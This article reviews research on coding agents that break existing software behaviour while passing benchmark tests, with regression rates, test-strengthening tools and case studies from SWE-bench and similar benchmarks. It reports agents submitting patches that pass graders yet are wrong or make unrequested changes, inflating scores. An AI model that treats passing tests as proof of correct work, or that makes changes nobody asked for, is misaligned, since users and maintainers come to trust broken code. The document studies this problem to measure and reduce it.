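Tests are still useful because most code isn't like this. A test of one input is evidence about other inputs if the code handles them the same way. The original function subtracts any discount that is no larger than the price, so a single test is evidence about that whole range. Larger discounts reach the floor, so they need their own test.

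Choosing tests well requires knowing the boundaries where a program's behavior changes, and a patch can create new ones. If an agent adds a special case for prices above $10,000, the existing tests probably don't check it, because that boundary didn't exist when people wrote them.

Goel and colleagues' results suggest that suites miss many such differences. When they applied their method to the developers' own patches for SWE-benchVerified, 33% of the code blocks appeared unneeded based on the tests alone, but only 3% did once the extra calls were taken into account. Most of the blocks that had appeared unneeded did change the program's behavior, but in ways the tests didn't check.

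One way to avoid the problem is to treat any behavior the tests don't check as free to change. Google comes close to this with what its engineers call the "Beyoncé Rule", which makes a product's own team repair damage that the product's tests missed. The rule exists because, at Google's scale, an infrastructure engineer can't track down every team that a change might affect. This reason is weaker for an agent that works in one repository and can search it for every call to the function it is editing.

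### Specifications and proofs

A written specification can cover every input. The shop could write, "For a price and a discount in dollars, return the price minus the discount, or 0 if the discount is larger." This rules out -3 without mentioning 5 or 8. It also describes what the shop wants, so it can show that the old program was wrong, which a test copied from the old program's output cannot do.

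Few programs have such a specification. *Software Change Contracts* (Yi, Qi and colleagues, 2014) says that what people expect from a program is "hardly ever formally captured". It proposes a smaller document, the change contract, in which a programmer need only specify how the new version should differ from the old one. The shop's contract would need one rule, for strings that end in a percent sign. Such a contract comes close to putting the preservation constraint in writing, with *L* stated explicitly.

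A proof that two programs are equivalent shows that they behave the same on every input. It needs no separate specification because the old program serves as one. But a patch that carries out a request usually has to change some behavior, so Kawaguchi, Lahiri and Rebelo (2010) consider ordinary equivalence checking of limited help for bug fixes and new features. In *Conditional equivalence*, they propose proving instead that two versions agree on a chosen subset of inputs.

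For the shop, that subset is the numeric discounts. If `d` is a number, `isinstance(d, str)` is false, so Python skips Patch A's new code and runs the old return statement. This proves that Patch A returns the same price as the original for every numeric discount, including those nobody tested.

For Patch B, the proof would have to show that `price - d` always equals `max(0, price - d)`, which is true only if the discount is no larger than the price. The proof fails because the discount can be larger, and this leads directly to a counterexample that the old tests missed, such as `apply_discount(5, 8)`.

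No general method can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, though people and software tools can prove it for many particular pairs. Such a proof covers only the inputs and effects that someone chose to include, and it can't determine what the request permits. For example, we can easily prove that Patch A changes the result for `"10"` without a percent sign, but only the shop can say whether it minds that change.

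## How often agents break tests that used to pass

Researchers can estimate how often agents break unrelated behavior by counting the pass-to-pass tests that fail, both after single requests and over long chains of them, but the estimate depends a great deal on what they count.

### Broken tests and breaking patches

Suppose an agent submits *n* patches. For patch *i*, let *m*ᵢ be the number of pass-to-pass tests that the grader runs and *b*ᵢ the number that fail. Two measures are common:

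- broken-test rate = (*b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ) / (*m*₁ + … + *m*ₙ)
- breaking-patch rate = (number of patches with *b*ᵢ ≥ 1) / *n*

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) report both rates for the same patches in *TDAD*. They ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, in compressed form on consumer hardware. It produced patches for 86 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches broke 562 of 9,245 pass-to-pass tests, a broken-test rate of 6.08%, but 26 of the 86 patches broke at least one test, a breaking-patch rate of 30.2%.

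The rates are far apart because most of the 26 patches broke only a small share of their tests, while a few broke a much larger share. One patch to the astronomy library Astropy broke all 322 of its tests, and another broke all 80. Together they account for 72% of the failures.

For someone deciding whether to trust an agent's patches, the breaking-patch rate is more useful than the broken-test rate, because it estimates the chance that a patch breaks something the tests check. Alonso and colleagues treat the broken-test rate as the main measure because it reflects severity, counting a patch that breaks 322 tests more heavily than one that breaks a single test. But the number of failures is a poor guide to the harm. An unclosed bracket can make hundreds of tests fail, and anyone who runs the program will notice it at once, while a patch that fails one test may have introduced a wrong price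 that nobody notices for months.

Whether a remedy appears to work also depends on the measure used. Alonso and colleagues built a tool that uses function calls, imports and file names to link each source file to the tests likely to depend on it. The tool writes these links to a text file called a test map. The agent got the map and 20 lines of instructions telling it to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures. In a separate run, the agent got general instructions to write tests before code, but was not told which existing tests to check.

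| Setup | Patches | Broken tests | Broken-test rate | Breaking patches | Breaking-patch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 86 | 562 of 9,245 | 6.08% | 26 | 30.2% |
| Test-first instructions | 75 | 799 of 8,040 | 9.94% | 25 | 33.3% |
| Test map | 74 | 155 of 8,536 | 1.82% | 25 | 33.8% |

By the broken-test rate, the map removed 70% of the problem and the test-first instructions made it much worse. By the number of breaking patches, nothing happened. (The paper prints 33.3% for the test map, but 25 of 74 is 33.8%.)

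With the map, the agent caused 407 fewer failures, and 390 of that reduction came from the two Astropy tasks. It broke 12 of the 322 tests on one and submitted no patch for the other. The increase under the test-first instructions also depends on a few patches, since four that broke every one of their tests caused 683 of the 799 failures. Alonso and colleagues suggest that long instructions left less room for useful code in a small model's limited context and encouraged more ambitious edits. They may be right, but so few patches can't establish this, and they ran no significance tests.

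They also propose a combined score, which is the percentage of requests resolved minus the regression rate times a multiplier above 1. The agent resolved 31% of the requests with the default prompt and 29% with the map. With a multiplier of 2, the map scores higher than the default prompt if the regression rate is the broken-test rate (25.4 versus 18.8), but lower if it is the breaking-patch rate (−38.6 versus −29.4).

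Neither measure counts regressions that the grader's tests miss, such as the one in Patch B. A breaking-patch rate is therefore a lower bound on how often an agent's patches violate the constraint, setting aside the occasional test that rejects a permitted change.

### Larger changes

Tasks in SWE-bench Verified usually require changing a few lines. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gives agents larger tasks and runs the whole test suite afterwards. All 199 tasks involve Scorch, a framework that compiles calculations on large arrays of numbers into fast code. Most tasks add a feature, and many require edits to compiler code that a large number of existing operations share, so a small mistake can break operations unrelated to the new feature.

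The suite suits this purpose well because it covers far more situations than a test such as `apply_discount(50, 5) == 45`. Most of its 160 to 280 test functions generate random arrays, run an operation on them, and compare the result with that of a trusted implementation. They repeat this for several ways of storing the data.

A task counts as passed if the patched repository passes all the old tests and any tests the agent added. The table gives each model's pass rate and its breaking-patch rate.

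| Model | Tasks passed | Patches that broke an old test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22.1% | 45.2% |

Better models mostly break old tests in fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 32 tasks, compared with 54 for its predecessor. But GPT-5.4 broke old tests in 17 more tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex, even though it passed five more tasks. A developer who chose between those two by pass rate alone would pick the one that breaks old tests more often.

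GPT-5.5 failed 19 tasks because it broke an old test, even though all the tests it had written for the new feature passed. It passed 117 tasks. Without the old tests, it would have passed 136, and 14% of those would have contained a known regression.

Two features of the benchmark probably raise these rates. First, the task descriptions told agents not to run the test suite, though some did anyway. Agents that followed the instruction had to avoid regressions by reasoning alone, whereas in ordinary work they could run the tests and fix what they had broken. Second, the benchmark has no reference patches to filter out old tests that the requested change makes invalid, so failures of those tests would count as regressions. This second effect is probably small because new features rarely make old tests invalid.

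### Which existing tests agents run

Agents can avoid most detectable regressions by running the right tests before they submit. Running the full suite is simplest, but it can take too long in a large repository, so an agent often has to choose which tests to run.

*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) used the records of five agents working on SWE-bench Verified to check how often each ran at least one test file containing pass-to-pass tests from the benchmark's grader. MASAI, an agent made of several specialized sub-agents, did so in 4% of cases. Agentless, which runs the existing tests first and then has a language model choose among them, did so in 45%. AutoCodeRover did so in 100% because it runs all the tests by default.

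The other two agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, let the model decide what to do next. They ran existing tests less often than the agents with a fixed procedure. All five used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, models from 2024, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The comparison between designs may still apply to newer models, since an agent with a built-in testing step doesn't depend on the model choosing to run tests.

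Ceka and colleagues also found that agents resolved more of the tasks on which they had run a relevant test file. This correlation doesn't show that running the tests helped, because an agent that has found the right part of the code is more likely both to fix it and to find its tests. The researchers also recorded only which test files an agent ran, not whether its patch passed them.

The study also defines a relevant test narrowly, as one that the grader runs. An agent that wrote Patch B and then ran `test_checkout.py`, which the shop's grader doesn't run, would discover its mistake, but the study would count that test as irrelevant. The results therefore show how often agents found the tests used to grade them, and those are not quite the same as the tests that their patches put at risk.

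### Twenty requests in a row

People usually make more than one request of a coding agent, and later requests build on the code it has already added to the repository. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measure what happens across 20 requests in their benchmark, BOBA-Bench.

Each of the 280 chains is a stretch of history from one of 140 open-source Python projects, divided into 20 consecutive changes. A change became a request only if it came with fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the change and pass after it. A language model wrote each request from those tests, and models from three different families checked that the request matched the tests. The developers' own patches had to pass every hidden test at every step, so every chain can be completed.

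An agent receives the 20 requests one at a time. Each request starts a new conversation, but the repository stays as the agent left it after the previous request. The agent can run code and tests, and it decides when to submit. The grader then runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, but the agent doesn't see the results. The agent receives the next request whether or not it succeeded on the last one.

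Cuadron and Gupta ran each of ten models eight times on every chain. In the table, a chain is complete if the final repository passes all the tests. It is clean if the agent also passed each request's tests at the first opportunity and never broke a passing test. The last column is the share of attempts in which a passing test broke at some point, even if the agent repaired it later.

| Model | Complete | Clean | Broke a passing test |
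|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

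Even the best model broke working behavior in more than a fifth of its attempts. Here too, a model's success rate doesn't measure how well it preserves existing behavior. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 completed almost the same share of chains, but the share of attempts that broke a passing test was about 10 percentage points higher for Fable 5.

A small risk per request is enough to produce these figures. If each request had the same independent chance *p* of breaking a passing test, the chance of at least one break in 20 requests would be 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. The rates in the table correspond to a *p* of about 1.3% to 2.8%. At 2%, about a third of 20-request projects would have at least one break. Real risks vary between requests, so these values are only illustrative.

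### Agents break their own earlier work

Cuadron and Gupta also had a language model classify the failed requests from each model's first attempts, with a second model re-running the doubtful cases. Among the failures classified as regressions, 1,251 involved a test that had been passing. In 1,111 of these cases (89%), the agent broke a hidden test for an earlier request in the same chain. In just 126, it broke only tests from the original repository.

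Suppose the shop's agent has added percentage discounts with Patch A. The next request is to accept strings such as `"$5"` as well. In a new conversation, the agent rewrites the code that reads strings, and `"10%"` stops working. The hidden percentage test, which was a fail-to-pass test for the previous request, now serves as a pass-to-pass test and fails.

SWE-bench can't show whether agents break their own earlier work, because it discards the agent's code after grading and starts every task from code that the developers wrote. Cuadron and Gupta name three properties that a benchmark needs to reveal such regressions: the agent's work persists, the requests depend on one another, and the agent can neither see nor rewrite the tests that decide correctness. SWE-bench lacks the first two but does withhold its new tests, so their claim that one-request benchmarks have none of these properties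 is too strong.

Later requests often concern code that earlier requests changed, so the earlier requests' tests are the most likely to fail. The agent also never sees those tests, whereas it can usually run the ones that came with the repository. A human developer would normally have added a test for percentages to the suite along with the feature, and would have seen it fail. The 89% therefore doesn't show that agents take more care with human code than with their own.

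The classification contains some errors. In an earlier run, Cuadron and Gupta had two models label the same failures, and the models agreed only 55% of the time. But the record of which tests failed doesn't depend on these labels. The agent broke a previously passing test in 1,403 of the 4,787 failed requests. In 1,153 of those (82%), the request's own tests all passed, so the agent had done what it was asked to do.

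The result for the small model in *TDAD* was very different. None of its patches passed the new tests while breaking an old one, so the pass-to-pass tests had no effect on the score. A weak model's regressions tend to accompany failures that the new tests catch anyway. As models get better at carrying out requests, more of their regressions occur in patches that pass the new tests, so only the old tests can reveal them.

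### Repairing without knowing what is wrong

One remedy is to tell the agent when it has failed. Cuadron and Gupta tested a minimal version in which the agent is told only that verification failed and gets one chance to repair its work before the next request. The average share of chains of requests completed rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model.

The repair round also raised the share of attempts that broke a passing test, by 3 to 9 points. The round indicates that something is wrong but not what, so the agent may rewrite correct code. Completion can still rise because it depends on the repository after the last request, by which time the agent may have repaired the damage.

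More specific information helps more. For the two models where this was tried, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds. The idea behind the test map is that an agent that knows which behavior is at risk can check it directly, and this result fits that idea better than *TDAD*'s own numbers do.

### Regressions over months of development

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses longer stretches of history. In each of its 100 tasks, agents must bring an old version of a project up to a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. An architect agent reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, which a programmer agent carries out. The tests then run again, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. The benchmark has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

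The main score uses the net number of passing tests. If the old version passes 100 tests and the later one passes 120, an agent that reaches 105 has closed a quarter of the gap. It gets the same score whether it fixed five tests and broke none or fixed fifteen and broke ten, so a net count can hide regressions.

Chen and colleagues report a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no passing test broke in any cycle. Most of the 20 models they tried scored below 25%, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50%, even though the architect could see the failing tests throughout. Some of these failures were probably temporary, since code often breaks partway through a large change, but the measure doesn't distinguish a test that failed for one cycle from one that was still failing at the end.

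They also conclude that regressions become more frequent but smaller as the work goes on. The evidence for this is thin. Regressions grew more frequent for 12 of the 20 models and smaller for 11, and splits like these would often occur by chance.

### Building on broken code

Unrepaired regressions can make later work harder. In BOBA-Bench, agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed, and requests failed about twice as often when they started from a broken repository as when they started from a clean one.

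Part of this could be because difficult requests come one after another. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) control for this by giving an agent the same request twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier work. They did this for the second and third changes in 100 three-change sequences built from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each run with two models, gave 1,996 such pairs.

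Agents resolved 5.6 percentage points fewer requests when they started from their own work. When all the earlier tests had to pass too, the gap grew to 14.0 points. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed some earlier test, and only 1.9% of the attempts that began from them ended with every test passing.

Some of these inherited failures are not regressions. If an agent never managed to add percentage discounts, the test for them still fails when the next request arrives, but nothing that worked has stopped working. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that splits text into lines incorrectly in the first task and then reuses the faulty code in the second. The preservation constraint didn't require the agent to repair that code, although a good developer would have noticed the fault.

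The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task. Agents then did 2.7 points better from their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). Similarly, Cuadron and Gupta found that when the code had passed every hidden test, agents did on average only 1 point worse with their own earlier work than with the developers'. Both results suggest that code that passes the earlier tests has most of what an agent needs for the next request.

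*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) is less reassuring. Patel, Hou and colleagues removed the bodies of functions from existing benchmark tasks and had an agent rewrite them. They kept a rewritten version only if it passed every pass-to-pass test and did not already solve the benchmark's issue. Then they gave the agent that issue twice, once with the developers' functions and once with the rewritten ones.

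Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The models were older than most of those in BOBA-Bench, and each ran only once per task and starting point, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Another possible reason is that BOBA-Bench checks an agent's code with tests that developers wrote for the behavior the agent had just added, while Patel and colleagues used the benchmarks' pass-to-pass tests.

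When an agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points, standard measures of code complexity didn't predict which one it would be. Changes in how the rewritten functions checked inputs or handled errors did. With such a change, the odds that the agent succeeded only from the developers' version were 1.83 times as high. Some rewritten functions rejected inputs that the originals accepted, and others silently returned a default value where the original raised an error. All of these functions had passed the pass-to-pass tests and so had been treated as equivalent to the originals.

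## Broken behavior that the tests do not detect

Patch B removes the price floor from `apply_discount` and still passes every test in the grader. To find out how common such patches are, researchers take patches that passed and look for broken behavior by running more of the developers' tests, generating new ones, or asking a project's maintainers to review the code.

### Unrun tests, unchecked results and unreached code

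Sometimes the right test exists, but the grader doesn't run it, as with `test_checkout.py` and Patch B.

A grader can also run a test and misread the result. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that the code that extracts test results from SWE-bench's logs often failed when an entry ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as the name of a pass-to-pass test. Using a corrected version, they found mistakes in the test lists for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 79 patches that had wrongly counted as passing.

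In other cases, the tests run the faulty code but don't check any result that the fault changes, which is how Patch B passes the shop's two old tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Sphinx, a documentation generator. A correct patch had to print Python expressions such as `A[1, 2]` without parentheses around the indices. One agent's patch always removed the parentheses, which turned the valid expression `A[()]` into the invalid `A[]`. The tests covered ordinary indices but not the empty case.

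Tests may also never reach the faulty code. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a patch to the symbolic mathematics library SymPy that catches an error type called `SympifyError` without defining it. Python looks up that name only when an error occurs, and no test caused one.

A coverage tool records which lines the tests run, so it can find code that no test reaches. It can't detect when a test runs a line without checking the result, so it would list Patch B's faulty line as covered.

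### The chance that damage escapes

Suppose a test suite detects each broken behavior with probability *c*, independently of the others. A patch that breaks *k* behaviors then passes with probability

(1 − *c*)ᵏ

If *c*, the chance that the tests detect a given broken behavior, is 0.6, a patch that breaks one behavior passes the tests 40% of the time, and a patch that breaks two passes 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. Tests are therefore better at stopping patches that break more behaviors. If equal numbers of patches break one behavior and two, about 71% of those that pass break only one.

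Goel and colleagues provide some real values for *c*. They inserted 1,962 small artificial bugs, such as a changed constant or a deleted statement, into code that agents had written or edited in 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They then checked which tests caught each bug. The table shows the model's results for the rates they found.

| Tests and location of the bugs | *c* | One break escapes | Two breaks escape |
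|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regression tests, all patched code | 45.6% | 54.4% | 29.6% |
| The benchmark's graded tests, all patched code | 77.1% | 22.9% | 5.2% |
| The benchmark's graded tests, needed code | 83.4% | 16.6% | 2.8% |
| The benchmark's graded tests, unneeded code | 31.2% | 68.8% | 47.3% |

The existing tests came only from files that the agents had edited, and many of the bugs were in new features that old tests couldn't have covered, so the first row probably understates how well old tests protect old behavior. The rate for unneeded code is low partly by definition, because a block counts as unneeded only if removing it makes no test fail. Still, if an agent makes a mistake in an edit that the request didn't call for, the graded tests are more likely to miss the mistake than to catch it.

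The model's weakest assumption is that the tests catch or miss each broken behavior independently. When they miss one because a module has few tests, they will probably miss the next one in that module too. Suppose half of all patches are in well-tested code, where *c* is 0.9, and half are in poorly tested code, where it is 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but the tests miss both breaks in (0.01 + 0.49)/2, or 25%, of two-break patches instead of 16%.

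### Running all of the developers' tests

The most direct way to find failures in tests that the grader doesn't run is to run every test. Wang and colleagues did this for 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's grader, written by CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, three systems from 2024 and early 2025. They ran every test file in the repository on each patch and on the reference patch, and counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference patch passed. To exclude flaky tests, they ran those tests 20 more times on the reference patch. They also ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as trailing spaces.

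The table shows the results, along with those of a second experiment in which they generated new tests.

| System | Passing patches | Failed another developer test | Differed from the reference in a generated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 91 (29.3%) |
| Learn-by-interact | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 97 (32.2%) |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 72 (27.2%) |
| All | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 260 (29.6%) |

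Running the developers' other tests, without writing any new ones, lowered the three systems' benchmark scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

One of the 68 failures is a CodeStory patch for the task django-13279. Django, a web framework, encodes the data it keeps about each visitor's session. The request was to use an older encoding when a certain setting is `sha1`. CodeStory's patch added an encoder for the older format, but Django's existing decoder for that format could not read the new encoder's output. A developer test of the decoder fails with this patch, but the grader doesn't run that test.

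Wang and colleagues describe all 68 patches as introducing regressions, but this one is a borderline case. The decoder still works on the data it could read before, so the fault is in the new encoder that the request called for. Their criterion compares each patch with the reference patch, not the old program, so it doesn't distinguish damage to existing behavior from a poor attempt at the request.

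### Generating tests that tell two patches apart

For the second experiment, Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff. It tries to write a test that gives different results for an agent's patch and the reference patch, in four steps:

1. It runs the developers' tests and records which functions call the code that either patch changed.
2. It selects up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code in the fewest calls.
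3. It gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other.
4. It runs each test 20 times under each patch, and keeps the test if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

The last step removes most, but not all, of the tests that fail at random. A test that fails in 5% of runs regardless of the patch would meet the condition about 46% of the time.

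PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches. Running all the developers' tests missed 215 of these. On a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found 56 differences, while two general-purpose test generators, designed to cover as much code as possible, found none. The generators often failed to produce working tests, so this result is weak evidence of how good their tests would have been.

### How silencing a false error silenced a true one

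A patch for sympy-22714 shows the kind of damage that such a test can expose. SymPy lets users create a point from two coordinates, and it checks that neither is imaginary:

```python
for c in coords:
    if im(c):
        raise ValueError("imaginary coordinate")
```

`im(c)` is the imaginary part of a coordinate. For the number 1 it is normally 0, which Python treats as false, so the check passes. But when users switch off SymPy's automatic evaluation, `im(1)` stays an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true. The check therefore rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2), and a user reported this as a bug.

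The reference patch changes the condition so that the error occurs only if SymPy knows that the imaginary part is not zero:

```python
if im(c).is_zero is False:
```

CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off:

```python
if evaluate and im(c):
```

CodeStory's patch removes the false error, but it also removes a correct one. PatchDiff's test creates `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the square root of −1. The reference patch rejects this point, and CodeStory's patch accepts it. The old program also rejected it, though only because it rejected every numeric point when evaluation was off. The request was about points with no imaginary coordinates, so it did not permit this change, and the patch violates the preservation constraint.

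Automated repair programs produced patches like this before coding agents existed. A 2015 study by Qi and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that most of the programs' patches that passed the tests were equivalent to deleting functionality.

### How many of the differences are faults

A difference from the reference patch is not necessarily a mistake. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand:

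| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: broke behavior unrelated to the request | 11 |
| Wrong: carried out only part of the request | 6 |
| Wrong: added irrelevant changes in behavior | 3 |
| Wrong: contained a plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Undecided | 51 |

Of the 22 wrong patches, 14 damaged other behavior and six were incomplete. The 14 include 11 that broke unrelated behavior and three with irrelevant changes, which are counted here because they also changed things outside the request. One of those three repeated a line of Django code, which put duplicate items in a list. Running all the developers' tests would have caught half of the 22 wrong patches.

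The 51 undecided patches differ from the reference in ways that the request doesn't cover. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when users tried to save a figure in a certain format. CodeStory's patch fixed the crash but left reloaded figures without a canvas, the object that draws them on the screen. The reference patch keeps the canvas available, and the request doesn't specify whether it should be.

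These undecided patches make the overall error rate very uncertain. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) points out that a test can show that a patch is wrong but never that it is right, and recommends working out a comparison under every possible verdict on the unsettled patches. Doing so here gives between 22 and 73 wrong patches in the sample. Scaling this up to all 260 and adding the 23 patches that only the developers' tests caught gives an error rate of between 11% and 31% for the 877 passing patches, before allowing for sampling error. Wang and colleagues' estimate is the bottom of this range, 11%, which would mean that the systems' scores were about 6 points too high.

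By the same scaling, if 14 of every 77 patches that differ from the reference made unrelated behavior worse, then roughly 5% of all passing patches did. The true figure is probably higher, because PatchDiff can't find every difference and some of the undecided patches may also have made unrelated behavior worse.

### Later agents and stronger tests

The systems in that study are old, and later ones solve many more tasks. But researchers who strengthened the benchmark's tests have continued to find wrong patches among those that passed.

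*UTBoost* has a language model read the issue and the code, choose where new tests belong, and write them. Whenever an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results on these tests, two of the researchers reviewed the case. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. Including patches affected by misread logs and similar results for SWE-bench Lite, a total of 345 wrong patches had counted as passing.

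The main example is an incomplete fix. The plotting library seaborn had to handle missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of numbers. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately, then raised an error if the lists had different lengths. The benchmark's test had a missing value in each list, so the lengths matched and the patch passed. The patch failed to do part of what the issue asked for, which is a serious fault but not a case of breaking unrelated behavior.

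*SWE-ABS* strengthens test suites in two stages. First, it finds the lines of code that the reference patch depends on or that depend on it, and has a language model write tests for any that the existing tests don't run. Second, a language model writes incorrect versions of the reference patch that still pass the tests, then writes new tests to reject them. This second stage is a form of mutation testing, which measures a test suite by how many deliberate faults it catches.

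The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. *UTBoost*'s tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the number of wrong patches found depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

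Newly generated tests exposed at least one wrong patch in each of 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had reached raised this to 198 tasks, and adding tests aimed at deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. At least close to a patch, code that tests run without checking the results seems to be a bigger problem than code they never run.

A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. In a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the strengthened tests exposed a wrong patch in 97 (65%), compared with 50% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The samples are not quite comparable, because every Pro task already had at least one passing patch.

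The 19.8% is probably too high as an estimate of patches that are certainly wrong. Wang and colleagues could not decide about two-thirds of the differences they inspected, but *SWE-ABS* has no category for undecided cases. It found and corrected overly strict tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, then counted every rejected patch as wrong. If it had dropped those 53 tasks instead, the tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

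*SWE-ABS* also does not report how many rejected patches broke existing behavior. It sorts 100 of them by type of error and finds 47 logic errors, 35 incomplete fixes, and 18 mistakes in smaller categories. Its conference presentation gives slightly different shares, with 46% logic errors and 29% incomplete fixes. A logic error could be either a regression or a failed attempt at the request.

These labels don't separate patches that broke something that had worked from patches that didn't. The Sphinx patch that printed `A[]` broke working behavior, but it is labeled a "boundary violation". A Django patch in the "logic error" group didn't break anything that had worked. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button, which appeared only for users with permission to change records. The request was to show it to users with permission to add records, but the agent's patch required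 both permissions, so users who could only add records still didn't see the button.

### Unrequested changes by current models

Goel and colleagues' November 2026 study covers much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They found the blocks of code that the tests didn't need. For each block, they ran extra calls on the program with the agent's patch, with the same patch minus the block, and with the developers' patch, to see whether the developers had made the same change in behavior.

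| What the extra calls showed | Unneeded blocks |
|---|---|
| The developers' patch made the same change | 1,263 (35.5%) |
| The developers' patch left the behavior alone | 1,586 (44.6%) |
| Mixed results, or the developers' patch matched neither version | 302 (8.5%) |
| The block had no visible effect | 408 (11.5%) |

The blocks in the first row were part of the task, even though no test checked them. Those in the second row, about a tenth of the roughly 15,000 blocks the agents wrote, changed behavior that the developers had left as it was. Some of these changes are surely improvements, such as a clearer error on bad input, so this is a count of unrequested changes, not faults. The test results don't distinguish the good changes from the bad ones, because the tests passed with or without each block.

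On SWE-bench Verified, models that solved more tasks did not write less unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per solved task, compared with 0.34 for Claude. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Developers therefore can't rely on better models to make fewer unrequested changes, especially in large tasks.

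It is harder to say whether agents do this more than people. Judged by the tests alone, the agents' patches contained slightly less unneeded code than the developers'. With the extra calls, an average of 7.5% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 3% for developers. But this second comparison favors the developers because their patch is the standard, so any block of theirs that changes behavior automatically counts as needed.

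### What maintainers reject

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one, without being told who had written it. The main results cover only the 265 pull requests that had passed SWE-bench Verified's grader.

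Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The models' adjusted scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the scores the grader gave them, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment.

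Only part of this gap comes from patches that broke other code. Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor quality. METR charts the share that broke other code for each model but doesn't give the figures in the text. The 24-point gap can't serve as a regression rate, because it includes patches that work but ignore a project's style conventions.

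The study is also poorly suited to finding regressions. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed tests and could not run the project's usual automatic checks, so they had to spot any breakage by reading. The study counted a patch with several faults under only one of them.

METR lists other limits of its study, which used one benchmark and one agent harness and included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents also had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets to revise a patch after review. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and many of the rejected ones could probably have been fixed with some feedback. But passing the tests clearly did not mean that a maintainer would accept a patch as it stood.

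### Remedies

Running the full test suite is the obvious first step, and Wang and colleagues recommend it as the default for benchmarks, except for tests of coding conventions. It takes longer, and it still misses broken behavior in code that no test runs or in results that no test checks.

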